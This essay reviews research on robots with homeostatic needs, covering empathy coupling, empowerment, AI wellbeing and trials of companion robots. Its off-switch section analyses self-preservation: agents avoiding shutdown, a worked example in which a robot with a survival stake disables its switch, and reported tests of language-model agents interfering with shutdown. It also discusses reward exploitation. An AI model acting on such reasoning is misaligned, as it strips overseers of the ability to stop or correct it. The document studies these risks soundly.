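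Man and Damasio thought a robot with feelings would be safe provided it also had empathy, which they described as "an obligatory link between its feelings and those of others". They did not claim that vulnerability alone would make a robot kind, and someone still has to build that link.

Crable describes one approach, in which the designer gives the AI internal variables that stand for its "health" and arranges for bad actions to upset them and good actions to steady them. However, if the designer decides which actions are bad, "health" is just another name for a reward, and the robot can exploit its gaps as the home robot exploited its face detector. Physical damage doesn't depend on a designer's list, but a robot can be unkind without being damaged, for example by frightening a child.

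### From self-protection to care

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, try to derive care from vulnerability itself. Damasio is one of the co-authors. Their argument has five main steps:

1. A robot is part of the world it acts in, so events can damage its sensors, its motors or the system that controls it.
2. Unless it makes an effort, it drifts towards states from which it cannot recover.
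3. To last a long time in a changing world, it has to keep many options open.
4. Other agents can widen or narrow those options, so the robot gains by keeping helpful ones in good condition.
5. The boundary between the robot and its surroundings is not fixed. Others who reliably coordinate with it can become part of what it protects.

Christov-Moore and colleagues measure options by empowerment, which is how much an agent's actions influence its future. In the simplest case, where an agent can reliably bring about any one of n outcomes, its empowerment is log₂ n bits. If the home robot can reach eight rooms, it has 3 bits of empowerment. If a closed door cuts it off from four of them, it has 2 bits, and with a flat battery it has none.

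An owner who opens the door for the robot raises its empowerment from 2 bits to 3, so the robot has a reason to keep the owner well. But the robot then values the owner only for being useful, as it does its charger. If the owner breaks a wrist and can no longer open doors, the robot has less reason to look after them just when they need more help.

Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that an agent may gain in the short term by restricting others, but argue that this often backfires when agents depend on one another for a long time. That is reasonable for partners of similar strength, but a frail person is less protected if the robot can get its power and repairs from someone else.

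The final step has a different weakness, because an agent can treat something as part of itself without caring what that thing wants. Drivers, for example, can feel the edges of a car as if it were part of their body. A robot that valued its owner as a predictable extension of itself might prefer an owner who never went out unexpectedly.

Christov-Moore and colleagues point to a simulation of an agent and its pet, in which the agent tries to keep its own future as varied as possible. The agent gives up some of its freedom so that the pet can move around more, although nobody gave it the goal of helping. It does this when its representation of its own situation includes the pet's states, because the pet's freedom then adds to the variety of the agent's own future. The agent's helpfulness therefore depends largely on what the designers chose to include in that representation.

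### Sharing food with a partner

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) is the most direct test of whether vulnerability leads to care. Its first simulation is based on Frans de Waal's experiments with capuchin monkeys, in which a monkey that could reach food shared it through a mesh with one that couldn't.

The simulation has two agents, a Possessor with food and a Partner without any. Each has either high or low energy. At every step, an agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low, where it stays until it gets food. The Possessor can eat, which sets its own energy to high, or pass the food, which does the same for the Partner. If either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row, the run ends for both.

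The Possessor learns by homeostatic reinforcement learning, so its reward is the fall in its drive. Yoshida and Man compared four versions:

| Version | Observes the Partner's energy | Partner's drive adds to its own | What it learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No empathy | No | No | It rarely passed food |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | It rarely passed food |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | It passed food often, whether or not the Partner needed it |
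| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | It passed food more selectively, when the Partner was low |

In the last two versions, the Possessor's drive is

D = D(own) + w × D(partner)

with w set to 0.5. Yoshida and Man call this homeostatic coupling. An agent's drive is 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low, a difference of about 2.94.

The arithmetic for a single step shows why observing the Partner made so little difference. Suppose the Possessor has high energy and the Partner has low energy. If the Possessor passes the food, it has a 10% risk of dropping to low energy, which adds 0.1 × 2.94 = 0.29 to its drive on average. Without coupling, passing does nothing to reduce the Possessor's drive, even if it can see that the Partner is hungry. With coupling, the Partner's recovery lowers the Possessor's drive by 0.5 × 2.94 = 1.47, so passing is the better choice.

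If both are hungry, eating the food lowers the Possessor's drive by 2.94 and passing it lowers the drive by only 1.47, so the Possessor feeds itself first. On this one-step calculation, the Possessor shares with a hungry Partner when w is above 0.1 and puts the Partner first only when w is above 1. The designer's choice of w determines how generous the agent is.

### Travelling, rescuing and reading expressions

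Yoshida and Man then made helping harder. In a second simulation, the Possessor has to fetch food from one end of a row of five positions and carry it to the Partner at the other. Energy is now a continuous number with a target of 0. It falls by 0.003 per step, each portion of food adds 0.1, and the run ends if either agent goes below −1 or above 1. In a third simulation, both agents move freely, but either can run so low on energy, or have such a bad accident, that it cannot move until the other feeds it. In both settings, agents learned to help only when their drives were coupled.

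In the simulations so far, the computer gave the agents their partner's exact energy level. Yoshida and Man also tested whether an agent could learn to infer that level. They gave both agents the same fixed network, which turned energy into an outward "expression" of five numbers. The Possessor learned to infer its own energy from its expressions, then applied what it had learned to the Partner. The next table shows how many steps both agents survived in the row of five positions, with 95% confidence intervals from 20 runs.

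| Version | With a trained reader | With an untrained reader |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive empathy | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Affective empathy | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Full empathy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

A Partner that starts at its target and never gets food lasts about 333 steps, so with cognitive empathy the pair survived about as long as if the Possessor had ignored the Partner. Coupling made a very large difference. Training the reader also helped, although the wide intervals make the size of that benefit uncertain. Yoshida and Man did not expect an untrained reader to help at all in this setting, and they have no firm explanation for why it did.

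These results count against the idea that an agent with needs will care about others once it understands their needs. They are weaker evidence against Christov-Moore and colleagues' argument from self-interest. The Possessor depended on the Partner, since the run ended for both if either failed, but its reward gave it almost no incentive to prolong the run. Without discounting, the rewards for falls in drive and the penalties for rises add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so a long run earns no more than a short one. An agent that valued its future options might have fed the Partner to keep itself going.

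Christov-Moore and colleagues cite the experiment as support for their account of care. It supports coupling, but coupling is something the designer adds. The experiment had no version in which the Possessor lacked needs of its own and only the Partner's drive counted, so nobody can tell whether being vulnerable contributed anything. Pepper, the robot in an earlier section, already included its user's needs in its plans without having a fragile body.

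### Coupling a robot to a person

A home robot could use the same formula, replacing the Partner's drive with the owner's need for company, but coupling a robot to a person is much harder than coupling it to a copy of itself. *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending such mechanisms to AI models that process both images and text.

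Yoshida and Man's agents could infer each other's internal states from their expressions because the same state produced the same expression in both. A robot with a low battery doesn't sigh or frown, so it can't learn from its own states what a person's frown means. The designer would have to train it on data from people, and it would then misread anyone who smiles out of politeness.

The agents with affective empathy were strongly motivated to help but couldn't tell whether help was needed. In the row of five positions, the Possessor fed the Partner at a wide range of energy levels, even though too much food could end the run. Similarly, a robot that treated its owner's loneliness as its own but measured it badly might keep visiting someone who wanted to be alone.

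The robot might also lower its drive by avoiding the person. The psychologist Daniel Batson found in the 1980s that people who were mainly upset by the sight of someone in pain often left when leaving was easy, while people who felt concern for the person tended to stay and help. The Possessor could not escape its coupling. If the home robot's drive rises only while its camera detects a sad face, leaving the room lowers the drive just as helping does. The designer can prevent this by having the robot keep its last estimate of how the owner is doing until it has new evidence.

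The weight w also needs protection from tampering. If someone changed it from 0.5 to −0.5, the robot would gain from the other's distress. Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018) describes a similar problem, demonstrated with two small humanoid NAO robots. One robot helped the other, which stood in for a person. After the experimenters made a very simple change to the helping robot's logic, it behaved competitively or aggressively.

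### The off switch

A robot can have a reason to avoid shutdown even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any goal gives a sufficiently capable agent this reason, because an agent can't pursue its goal while it is off. His example was a chess-playing machine, which would win fewer games if somebody unplugged it. He argued that such agents would also tend to acquire resources and resist changes to their goals.

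Omohundro's argument assumes that the agent can predict what the switch does and plan around it. The desktop robot Mini chose among a few actions and could not plan to protect its power supply. The argument matters more for robots that plan with language models. In some tests, language-model agents have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

A built-in need to survive makes the problem worse because that need is never finally met, so the robot always has a reason to stay on. A robot whose only goal is to fetch a pair of glasses has no such reason once it has delivered them.

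Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) how uncertainty about what people want can give a robot a reason not to disable its off switch. Suppose a home robot is deciding whether to clear some papers off the floor. There is a 60% chance that this would help its owner (worth 5) and a 40% chance that it would ruin the owner's work (worth −6). The owner knows which is true and will switch the robot off if it is about to do harm.

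| What the robot does | Expected value to the owner |
|---|---|
| Disables the switch and clears the papers | 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 6 = 0.6 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Announces its plan and lets the owner decide | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 3.0 |

A robot that cares only about the owner's interests does best by letting the owner decide. If the robot also has a need to survive and counts every shutdown as a loss of s, letting the owner decide is worth 3 − 0.4s to it, while disabling the switch is still worth 0.6. The robot therefore does better by disabling the switch when s is greater than 6.

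Uncertainty can't solve this part of the problem. The robot lets the owner decide about the papers because the owner knows more about them. But it measures its own battery and damage directly, so it has no similar reason to trust the owner's judgement about its survival. Uncertainty also works less well if the owner makes mistakes, because a robot that is confident in its plan then does worse by waiting for permission.

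Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that a robot motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction, but argue that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous. A vulnerable agent, they suggest, may accept correction because it shares our priorities. They also expect an agent that has experienced irreversible loss to be cautious about drastic actions. For example, it might learn that opening a jar is easier to undo than smashing it.

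That kind of caution would be useful, but by their definition a robot that is switched off has zero empowerment, because none of its actions has any effect. A robot that maximises empowerment would therefore try to avoid being switched off by its owner much as it would try to avoid falling down the stairs, unless its designer makes an exception.

Crable argues that threatening an AI with shutdown to enforce good behaviour could teach it to avoid detection instead. The threat works only on a system that has a reason to avoid shutdown, and that same reason makes the off switch unreliable.

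### Needs with an upper limit

A homeostatic need has a target, which may make it safer than a goal of getting as much of something as possible. Roland Pihlakas and his co-workers have argued for giving AI agents goals of this kind. An agent has no reason to go past its target, since too much is as bad as too little. If it has several such goals, it also has a reason to balance them, because correcting a large deviation is worth more than eliminating a small one.

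The advantage of a target range is that the home robot stops talking when its deficit reaches 0.20. If its designer had told it to maximise conversation, it would always have a reason to continue for another hour. Similarly, a robot that keeps its charge between 40% and 80% doesn't need a second battery, while one that maximises stored energy could use any number of them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has objected to limits of this sort. An agent whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips can never be completely certain that it has done so, so it may keep counting them and building better counting equipment. Similarly, a robot with a charge of 80% could still try to make its power supply for tomorrow more certain.

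How much this matters depends on how far ahead the robot plans. Suppose it has a 1% chance each day of being stranded with a flat battery, and could cut that chance to 0.1% by taking control of a second charger.

| Period | Chance of never being stranded, one charger | With a second charger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 99% | 99.9% |
| 30 days | 74% | 97% |
| 1 year | 3% | 69% |

The extra charger is almost useless to a robot that plans one day ahead but very useful to one that plans a year ahead, even if both have the same target range for their batteries. Christov-Moore and colleagues likewise begin with an agent that keeps its condition steady and end with one that maximises its options over a long future. So besides setting an upper limit on the variable, the designer has to limit how far ahead the robot plans to protect the need and what it may do to protect it.

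The agent must also keep to the limit in practice. In 2025, Pihlakas and his co-workers reported tests in which language models had to hold simulated quantities near a target. The models often did so at first but later started maximising one quantity. A designer can't assume that a language model will stay within a target range for months just because it was told the range.

Designers also need to decide what happens to the home robot's needs while it is off. Suppose its social deficit is 0.50 when someone switches it off for three hours:

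- If the deficit keeps growing, it is 0.80 when the robot restarts. A robot that learns from changes in its deficit records a loss of 0.30 and may learn to avoid the switch.
- If the robot restarts with a deficit of zero, it records a gain of 0.50. That is more than it gets from half an hour of conversation, so it may learn to annoy people until they switch it off.
- If the deficit is still 0.50, the robot records neither a gain nor a loss.

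Freezing the deficit is the best of these choices for a robot that learns this way. The same problem arises if a refusal lowers the deficit to 0.20, as suggested earlier. The designer has to leave that drop out of the reward, or the robot will learn that a refusal is as good as a conversation.

The robot can keep its need for energy, as long as the designer allows it to act on that need only by driving to the charger or asking for help. A switch that physically cuts the power adds protection, because it works even if the software is faulty.

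### Whether an unmet need matters morally

Some philosophers think that unmet desires could be bad for an AI system itself, apart from their effects on people, even if the system feels nothing.

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) rely partly on the popular theory that someone's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. They combine it with widely held theories of desire. On one of these, desiring something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. An artificial system can have such dispositions, and if it does, it has desires and its life can go better or worse.

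Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply this argument mainly to language agents, which combine a language model with stored memories, goals and plans. In one simulated town, an agent had the goal of organising a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do and used their answers in its planning. They argue that the agent's behaviour is hard to explain without saying that it wanted the party to happen.

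They are more doubtful about simple systems. They place self-driving cars much further from adult humans than language agents are, and compare the question to whether earthworms have desires. The home robot's social deficit has fixed thresholds, so it belongs near the simple end. But if the designer adds a language model that remembers past conversations and plans how to get more of them, the robot becomes much more like the agent with the party.

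Some versions of the theory count only certain desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss Warren Quinn's example of a man in a strange state that makes him turn on every radio he sees, although nothing about it appeals to him. Turning on another radio doesn't seem to make his life better. A robot that seeks company because a number has reached 0.50 may be in a similar position. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a system might be genuinely attracted to an action when it chooses it by reasoning towards its basic goals. A robot that plans would pass this test more easily than one that follows a fixed rule.

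| View | Does the home robot's unmet need for company matter for its own sake? |
|---|---|
| Every disposition to pursue something is a desire, and satisfying desires is good for whoever has them | Yes, at least a little |
| Only desires that work through reasoning count | Probably not with fixed rules, possibly with a planner |
| Only conscious beings have wellbeing | No, unless the robot is conscious |

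The last view is the main obstacle to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument. Its defenders hold that nothing can be good or bad for a being unless it has conscious experiences. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that people's lives can improve without any change in their experience, as when a wish comes true while they are asleep. They also imagine a being that behaves exactly like a human but experiences nothing. If it began to experience only a plain white visual field, they say, it is hard to see why satisfying its desires should start to be good for it.

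The white field example shows that a bit of unrelated experience isn't what matters. But a defender of the consciousness requirement can reply that the desires themselves must involve experience, as thirst does, and the example doesn't refute this. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider it ad hoc to single out a special kind of desire. The sleeper has also been conscious before and will be again, while the home robot may never be. The case for moral concern remains weak for a robot with a few numerical deficits.

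Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't claim to be certain that some current AI systems have wellbeing, but they consider it reasonable to be at least 10% confident. They argue that even a modest probability should affect what people do. For example, it would clearly be wrong to press a button that wins you ten dollars but tortures a figure in a video if there were a 10% chance that the figure was a real person and not a dummy.

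That example combines a trivial benefit with a terrible harm. Switching off a home robot so that its owner can sleep has a real benefit, and a few hours without company presumably does the robot little harm, if any. If the desire theory is right, designers can also do more for the robot than owners can, by making its needs grow slowly enough that the household can meet them and they seldom go unmet for long.

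### Building robots to which people owe nothing

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that people shouldn't create this problem. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she points out that designers determine a robot's goals. A robot can be frustrated only if someone gives it goals it can't meet, and frustration can distress it only if someone designs it that way. She concludes that it would be wrong to build robots to which people have moral obligations, because such obligations are avoidable and would take time and resources away from other people.

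Bryson's position conflicts directly with Man and Damasio's proposal to build robots with an equivalent of feelings. In an interview in Science News' *‘Feeling & Knowing’ explores the origin and evolution of consciousness*, Damasio said that robots would need some vulnerability to become conscious. If he is right, the vulnerability intended to make a robot care about people could also make it a being that people can hurt. *Artificial consciousness* reports a call for a moratorium on artificial consciousness research until 2050, because a conscious machine might suffer. It also mentions proposals for machines that would be conscious without suffering, in something like a Buddhist meditative state.

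Bryson's advice is harder to follow if Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are right. Companies have commercial reasons to build agents that remember, plan and pursue goals, and on the desire theory those features could create unintended obligations to the agents. Avoiding distress would not be enough to prevent this, because an unmet desire could matter even if the agent felt nothing about it.

Designers of home robots, though, can follow Bryson's advice and give up very little. A robot can charge itself, seek company and stop when a motor overheats without any general goal of surviving. It can keep a backup of what it has learned, so that losing its body doesn't erase years of memories. Designers who want it to respond to its owner's needs can include those needs directly in its plans, as Pepper's designers did. None of this requires the robot to feel or display distress when a need goes unmet,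 and such a display could make people reluctant to switch it off.

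## Testing whether people benefit

Suppose an owner feels less lonely after three months with a home robot. The robot's needs may have helped by leading it to come over and talk. But the owner may also feel better from stroking its soft body, talking to the researchers who visited, or the arrival of spring. To separate these causes, a researcher has to compare owners of this robot with people who, over the same months, had the same visits and an otherwise identical robot without needs.

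### A comparison robot with borrowed timing

The comparison robot should have the same body, voice and phrases and approach its owner as often, but its timing should not depend on its own deficit. A researcher can arrange this by replaying the times when a robot with needs approached someone in another home, much as Scheunemann replayed recorded changes in the third BB8 study. Random times would also work if the total number of approaches stays the same.

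The two robots then differ only in whether their timing depends on what has happened to them. The home robot that talked from 13:00 to 13:30 would normally return at 16:30. At 15:00 its owner wants company and chats with it for half an hour, which lowers its deficit from 0.35 to 0.05. The deficit now won't reach 0.50 until 20:00, so the robot skips the 16:30 visit. The replaying robot still visits at 16:30. Any benefit people get from the robot's needs, beyond the visits themselves, must come from adjustments like this one.

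Both robots should check in the same way whether the owner is available. Otherwise the replaying robot would interrupt more phone calls, and the test would mostly measure the effect of those interruptions.

Two more groups show how much of the benefit comes from other causes. This table uses invented numbers for the average drop in points on a loneliness questionnaire.

| Group | What it adds to the row above | Fall in loneliness |
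|---|---|---|
| No robot | | 2 |
| Robot that only responds | A body to hold and talk to | 4 |
| Robot that approaches at replayed times | Initiative | 5 |
| Robot that approaches because of its needs | Timing that depends on its needs | 6 |

A study that followed only the last group would report a fall of 6 points, but the needs account for just 1 of them.

The test also has to continue after the robot's novelty wears off. In *Older adults using Pleo for two weeks*, Baisch and Kolling (2026) found that longer use of a toy dinosaur robot seemed to go with lower acceptance, especially among lonely people. They suggest that dealing with an artificial companion may have made these people more aware of their loneliness. A half-hour session would miss such a change. In a three-month test, the last few weeks would be much more informative than the first few.

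Finally, the researcher needs to measure more than whether people like the robot. In Low (2025), *LOVOT*, 11 patients and 8 staff at a Singapore hospital rated a companion robot after using it for 10 to 15 minutes at a time, and 78% of the feedback on its sociability was positive. But a patient can find a robot sociable and still go home just as lonely. Better measures include loneliness, time spent with other people and, in a care home, how much help a resident needs from staff. A test of a robot that starts interactions should also record drawbacks, such as how often people refused it or switched it off.

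### What the usual questionnaires measure

Two questionnaires appear in many studies of social robots. The System Usability Scale, which John Brooke devised in the 1980s, has ten statements about a product, half of them favourable and half unfavourable. People rate their agreement with each from 1 to 5. The researcher converts each answer to between 0 and 4 points, where 4 is best for the product, adds up the points and multiplies the total by 2.5. Someone who gives the second-best answer every time produces a score of

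10 × 3 × 2.5 = 75

so a score of 75 doesn't mean that 75% of people found the product usable.

In the Godspeed questionnaire, which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009, people rate a robot from 1 to 5 between pairs of opposite words such as "machinelike" and "humanlike". The averages give scores for anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety. For perceived safety, people instead rate their own feelings, from anxious to relaxed, agitated to calm, and quiescent to surprised. If surprise counts against safety, a robot that does something unexpected can get a lower score without anyone feeling in danger.

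Both questionnaires are useful for finding problems in a design, but neither measures whether people are better off for having the robot. A confusing menu should lower the usability score, and a robot that makes people tense should score badly for perceived safety.

### Half an hour with Mini

Maroto-Gómez and colleagues used these questionnaires in 2023 to test the later version of Mini. Each participant sat in front of Mini for one session of about 30 minutes, which included filling in the questionnaire. None had met a social robot in person before.

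| | Usability experiment | Impressions experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 30 members of a university, aged 18 to 52 | 19 members of the public, aged 18 to 56 |
| Who chose the activities | Mini and the participant, about half each | Mini |
| Questionnaire | System Usability Scale | Godspeed |
| Scores | 81.08 out of 100 | Likeability 4.16, intelligence 4.28, animacy 4.07, anthropomorphism 3.81, perceived safety 3.15 out of 5 |

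The team counts any usability score above 80 as excellent. The standard deviation was 11.46, so the 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about 77 to 85. Mini was clearly easy to use, but a different group of 30 people might well have given it an average just below 80. The software also worked reliably, with eight failures in the 30 sessions, five of them in speech recognition.

Perceived safety was the weak point. Scores on this scale ranged from 3.70 to 4.38 in the other studies the team compared. Maroto-Gómez and colleagues suggest that people felt less safe because they couldn't influence what the robot decided to do. This is plausible, since Mini chose all three activities in the impressions experiment, using predictions from a 30-question form about the participant. But the team had told everyone how to cancel an activity, so participants had some influence. Changing an activity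 took about 43 seconds in the usability experiment, and a person who waited that long might have doubted whether the robot had noticed.

The team could have tested its explanation by giving the Godspeed questionnaire to the people who chose half of their activities. If this group felt safer than those who chose none, lack of influence would be a likely cause. The team also suggests that people feel safer judging a robot on video than in person, and says that the studies it compared its results with used videos.

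Neither experiment had a comparison robot, so nobody can tell how much Mini's needs contributed to its likeability score of 4.16. They probably contributed little, because this version of Mini acts on its needs only when nobody is ready to interact, and the participants sat down ready to play. The scores mainly reflect Mini's games, its voice and its choice of activities.

### Autonomy and perceived threat

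*Can We Control It?* (2017), by Jakub Złotowski, Kumar Yogeeswaran and Christoph Bartneck, directly tested whether autonomy makes robots seem threatening. The researchers showed people a video of robots, telling some that the robots could disregard human commands and others that the robots only followed them. Viewers who believed the robots were autonomous saw them as a greater threat to human jobs and safety, and to what makes humans distinctive. They also had more negative attitudes to robots in general and were more opposed to robotics research.

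This result is a reason to be careful about advertising a robot as having a will of its own. It is weaker evidence about living with a robot that has needs, because autonomy in the experiment meant the ability to ignore orders. A home robot can start a conversation unasked and still leave as soon as its owner says "not now". The viewers also saw the robots only on a screen, so they had no chance to discover that a particular robot was harmless.

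A useful replication would put people in a room with a robot and separately vary whether it starts interactions and whether it stops when told to. If people find only the disobedient robots threatening, designers can allow initiative as long as the stop command always works. If people also find obedient robots threatening when they start interactions, a reliable stop command won't be enough. The Mini results can't settle this, because every participant met the same robot.

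### Watching someone look after Mini

A robot with needs can also give people something to look after. In the 2026 study of Mini by García-Martínez and colleagues, participants watched videos filmed from the user's point of view. When Mini said it was bored, hungry or thirsty, the user picked up a teddy bear, a doughnut or a bottle of water and rubbed it on the robot's belly, where a reader detected the object's radio tag. Mini then thanked the user.

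The two robots had the same needs, but only the orange one could see the objects and ask for the right one. On scales from 1 to 7, the 133 participants gave these average ratings:

| | Orange robot | Blue robot |
|---|---|---|
| Sociability | 5.28 | 3.64 |
| Agency (seeming intelligent and intentional) | 3.87 | 3.11 |
| Animacy | 4.91 | 3.80 |
| Disturbance | 2.44 | 2.72 |

A separate question asked whether either robot was aware of its own state and its environment. 108 people chose only the orange one, although hunger, thirst and boredom worked the same way in both. The question combined two kinds of awareness, so some people may have considered only whether the robots were aware of the objects on the table. Still, people can judge a robot's needs only by what it says and does, so a robot that expresses a need badly may make no better impression than one without that need.

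Participants also described the robots in their own words, and 25 of the 102 usable answers called the blue robot passive or dependent on the user. One person found it "more infantile". Three thought the orange robot could be too explicit or insistent. Some people may enjoy being needed and others may find it tiresome, but this study can't show how many, because its participants watched somebody else look after the robot for a few minutes. Their average age was 39, whereas the Madrid group intends Mini for older people. The robot with the better attention system was always orange, so the colour may have affected the ratings. García-Martínez and colleagues plan to test the parts of the system separately, including the needs.

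### Robin, the toddler with diabetes

Robin is an example of how looking after a robot might help people. Lola Cañamero and Matthew Lewis, at the University of Hertfordshire, designed it for children aged 7 to 12 with type 1 diabetes, who are starting to manage the condition themselves. These children have to balance insulin, food and exercise, and recognise when their blood glucose is too high or too low. The San Raffaele Hospital in Milan already used toys as "patients" to teach younger children.

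Cañamero and Lewis (2016) explain in *Making New “New AI” Friends* that the robot Robin should improve children's perceived self-efficacy, meaning their belief that they can carry out a particular task. The psychologist Albert Bandura argued that succeeding at a task is the best way to strengthen this belief, so Robin gives children a chance to manage someone else's diabetes before they have to manage their own without help.

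Robin is a small humanoid NAO robot that behaves like a toddler. Its designers gave it several needs and deliberately made it unable to meet all of them alone.

| Variable | What Robin can do alone | What the child can do |
|---|---|---|
| Social contact | Look for faces | Stay with it, stroke it, hug it |
| Nutrition | Eat some toy food | Feed it |
| Rest | Sit down and recover | Let it rest |
| Play | Explore and use toys | Join in |
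| Blood glucose | Nothing reliable, since eating only raises it | Measure it, then give insulin or sugary food |

Robin looks tired if it has moved around too much, but also if its glucose is too high or too low. A child has to use a wireless glucose meter to find out why. This ambiguity reproduces a problem the children themselves face, though it would be a fault in a robot that needed someone to open a door.

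Photographs of Robin's "family" hung on the playroom walls. Robin detected them as faces, and they helped satisfy its social need, as the film poster did for the home robot described earlier. Cañamero and Lewis intended this. The photographs sometimes drew Robin away from the child, which made it seem more independent, and many children followed it to look at the pictures too.

#### What the children did

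*An Embodied AI Approach to Individual Differences* (Lewis, Oleari and colleagues, 2015) describes pilots with 17 diabetic children, three at the hospital and 14 at a summer camp. An adult introduced each child to Robin, showed them how to feed it and use the meter, then left them alone with the robot for about 15 minutes. The children could phone for help.

All 17 children responded when Robin asked for food, drink or a hug, and none showed signs of wanting to leave early. Eleven described Robin as "lovable" and two as "strange". Earlier tests with children who didn't have diabetes had shown that sounds and gestures alone were too hard to interpret, so the team had added a few spoken Italian words. With the words added, all 17 said Robin's needs and desires were at least sometimes easy to guess.

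Some children entertained Robin almost constantly or carried it around the room, while others let it wander and reacted only when it asked for something. Lewis and colleagues argue that Robin's needs let one program suit both groups. Seeing a face often increased its motivation for social contact, and it would open its arms for a hug. If a child left it alone, its social need grew until it asked for attention. This is an advantage over a fixed script, although a timer that triggered a request for a hug after a few quiet minutes might have worked as well.

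Two boys who met Robin together handled one of the hardest situations correctly. When Robin was tired, they measured its glucose, found it normal, discussed what to do and gave no treatment. On his second visit, a boy who had phoned for advice on his first showed another child how to use the meter and reported the reading with apparent pride.

A ten-year-old girl did less well. When Robin's glucose fell too low, she stroked its head but didn't measure anything until an adult came back and asked whether she had. Afterwards she rated the game as "very easy" and said she didn't want an adult there to help. Her answers suggest that a trial of Robin should measure what children do as well as how confident they feel, because a child who feels sure of managing low blood glucose but doesn't check for it could be in danger.

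#### What remains to be tested

The experimenters watched each session remotely. If Robin's glucose hadn't become too high or too low by itself, they changed it, and they returned it to normal before the child left. Every child therefore had a problem to solve and saw Robin recover, which makes sense in an exercise meant to build confidence. But this also means Robin's recovery isn't evidence that the child treated it correctly.

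Cañamero and Lewis state that Robin's effect on self-efficacy still needs to be assessed. The pilots had no comparison group that practised with an ordinary toy or a scripted robot. At the camp, the children had volunteered by joining a waiting list, and all of them had already met another NAO robot that taught them about diabetes. The pilots do show that children will care for a robot with needs, and that some apply what they know about diabetes while doing so.

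### Companion robots in homes and care homes

Commercial robots have reached many more people. Lovot, from the Japanese company GROOVE X, is a soft robot on wheels that follows people around and asks them to pick it up. Researchers have studied it mostly with older people.

In three Danish nursing homes, 42 people with dementia spent time with Lovot, 12 of them individually over four weeks and the others in groups over 12 weeks. *Use of a Social Robot (LOVOT) for Persons With Dementia* reports no clinically significant change in their well-being, but their facial expressions tended to be less negative after a session than before it. These results suggest that Lovot gave people pleasant moments without improving their lives overall. Such moments are worth having at a late stage of dementia, but a visit from a person or a dog might have had the same effect.

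Studies with people who live alone have been more encouraging, but their designs are weak. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a pilot with no control group in which 15 single older adults became less lonely and happier over repeated meetings with Lovot. *Improving the Social Well-Being of Single Older Adults* also reports that people benefited from Lovot's company, based on interviews with a small group of women in Singapore. In Canada, Hung, Wong and colleagues observed and interviewed 36 care home residents over four weekly sessions, which can show how people make sense of a robot but not whether it makes them less lonely.

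The largest of these projects involved 105 older people and 66 children with high support needs in Singapore, over 12 weeks. In *First of its kind Singapore study shows AI social robots improve well-being*, Temasek Foundation announced gains for both groups and their carers. The foundation was a partner in the project, so the gains it announced need checking against the full results.

Trials with a control group give better evidence that some robots can reduce loneliness. The same review describes a two-month study of 60 older adults living alone, half of whom had an AI care robot. Loneliness, social isolation and depression improved significantly more in the group with the robot. Loneliness and depression also fell in some groups of people who used another robot, Hyodol, but these reductions were not statistically significant.

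In 2008, Marian Banks, Lisa Willoughby and William Banks reported a trial in which 38 nursing home residents had weekly visits from a living dog, from Sony's robot dog Aibo, or from neither. Both kinds of visit reduced loneliness compared with no visits. The trial found no significant difference between the dog and the robot, but with about a dozen people per group, it could easily have missed one. The trial also didn't test an Aibo without simulated needs, or visits without a dog or robot, so residents may have benefited mainly from having a weekly event to look forward to.

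### What Moflin's and Familiar's makers claim

Casio describes its palm-sized robot Moflin as having "emotions like a living creature", and says it develops its own mannerisms over 50 days with an owner. Ichikawa Erina, who planned the product, thinks a robot that only sought attention would be tiresome, so Moflin can also get over its moods by itself. This sensibly avoids giving it a need that the household has no time to meet. Casio had sold more than 20,000 Moflins by the end of 2025, which shows that people want such a robot, but these sales, like Nicobo's, don't show how owners feel after a year with one.

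The Familiar is a furry four-legged robot from a company whose staff include engineers from Disney, Boston Dynamics and iRobot. Colin Angle, the former head of iRobot, showed a prototype in May 2026, and Banino (2026), in *The AI experts behind this adorable robot*, expects it to go on sale in 2027. According to the company, the robot learns its owners' routines and moods. If someone has sat still for a long time, it comes over and invites them to get up or go outside. As described, the robot responds to the person's state and not to a deficit of its own, so it may start interactions without having needs in the sense used here.

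Ira Renfrew, one of the company's founders, told Banino that the measure of success is "whether you end up more connected to your life", not how much time people spend with the robot. A trial could test this by counting how often owners go out or see other people before they get a Familiar and again some months later, and comparing the results with those of people on a waiting list. Until someone runs such a trial, the company's claim only describes what it hopes to achieve.

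### The quiet Lovot and the active Lovot

None of these studies separates the effect of a robot's needs from that of a cute body or extra attention. The third BB8 study came closer, because it compared robots with the same body and nearly the same movements, but it tested curiosity over a few minutes and measured people's impressions.

A registered trial with a better design, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Robotic Support for Enhanced Later Life (RoSELL)* (2025), compares three groups of older people in long-term care. One group gets a quiet Lovot that sits still and responds only to touch, another gets a Lovot that moves around and starts interactions, and the third gets no robot. Sessions run five days a week for a month, and participants answer questions about their well-being every week. The outcomes include loneliness and depression.

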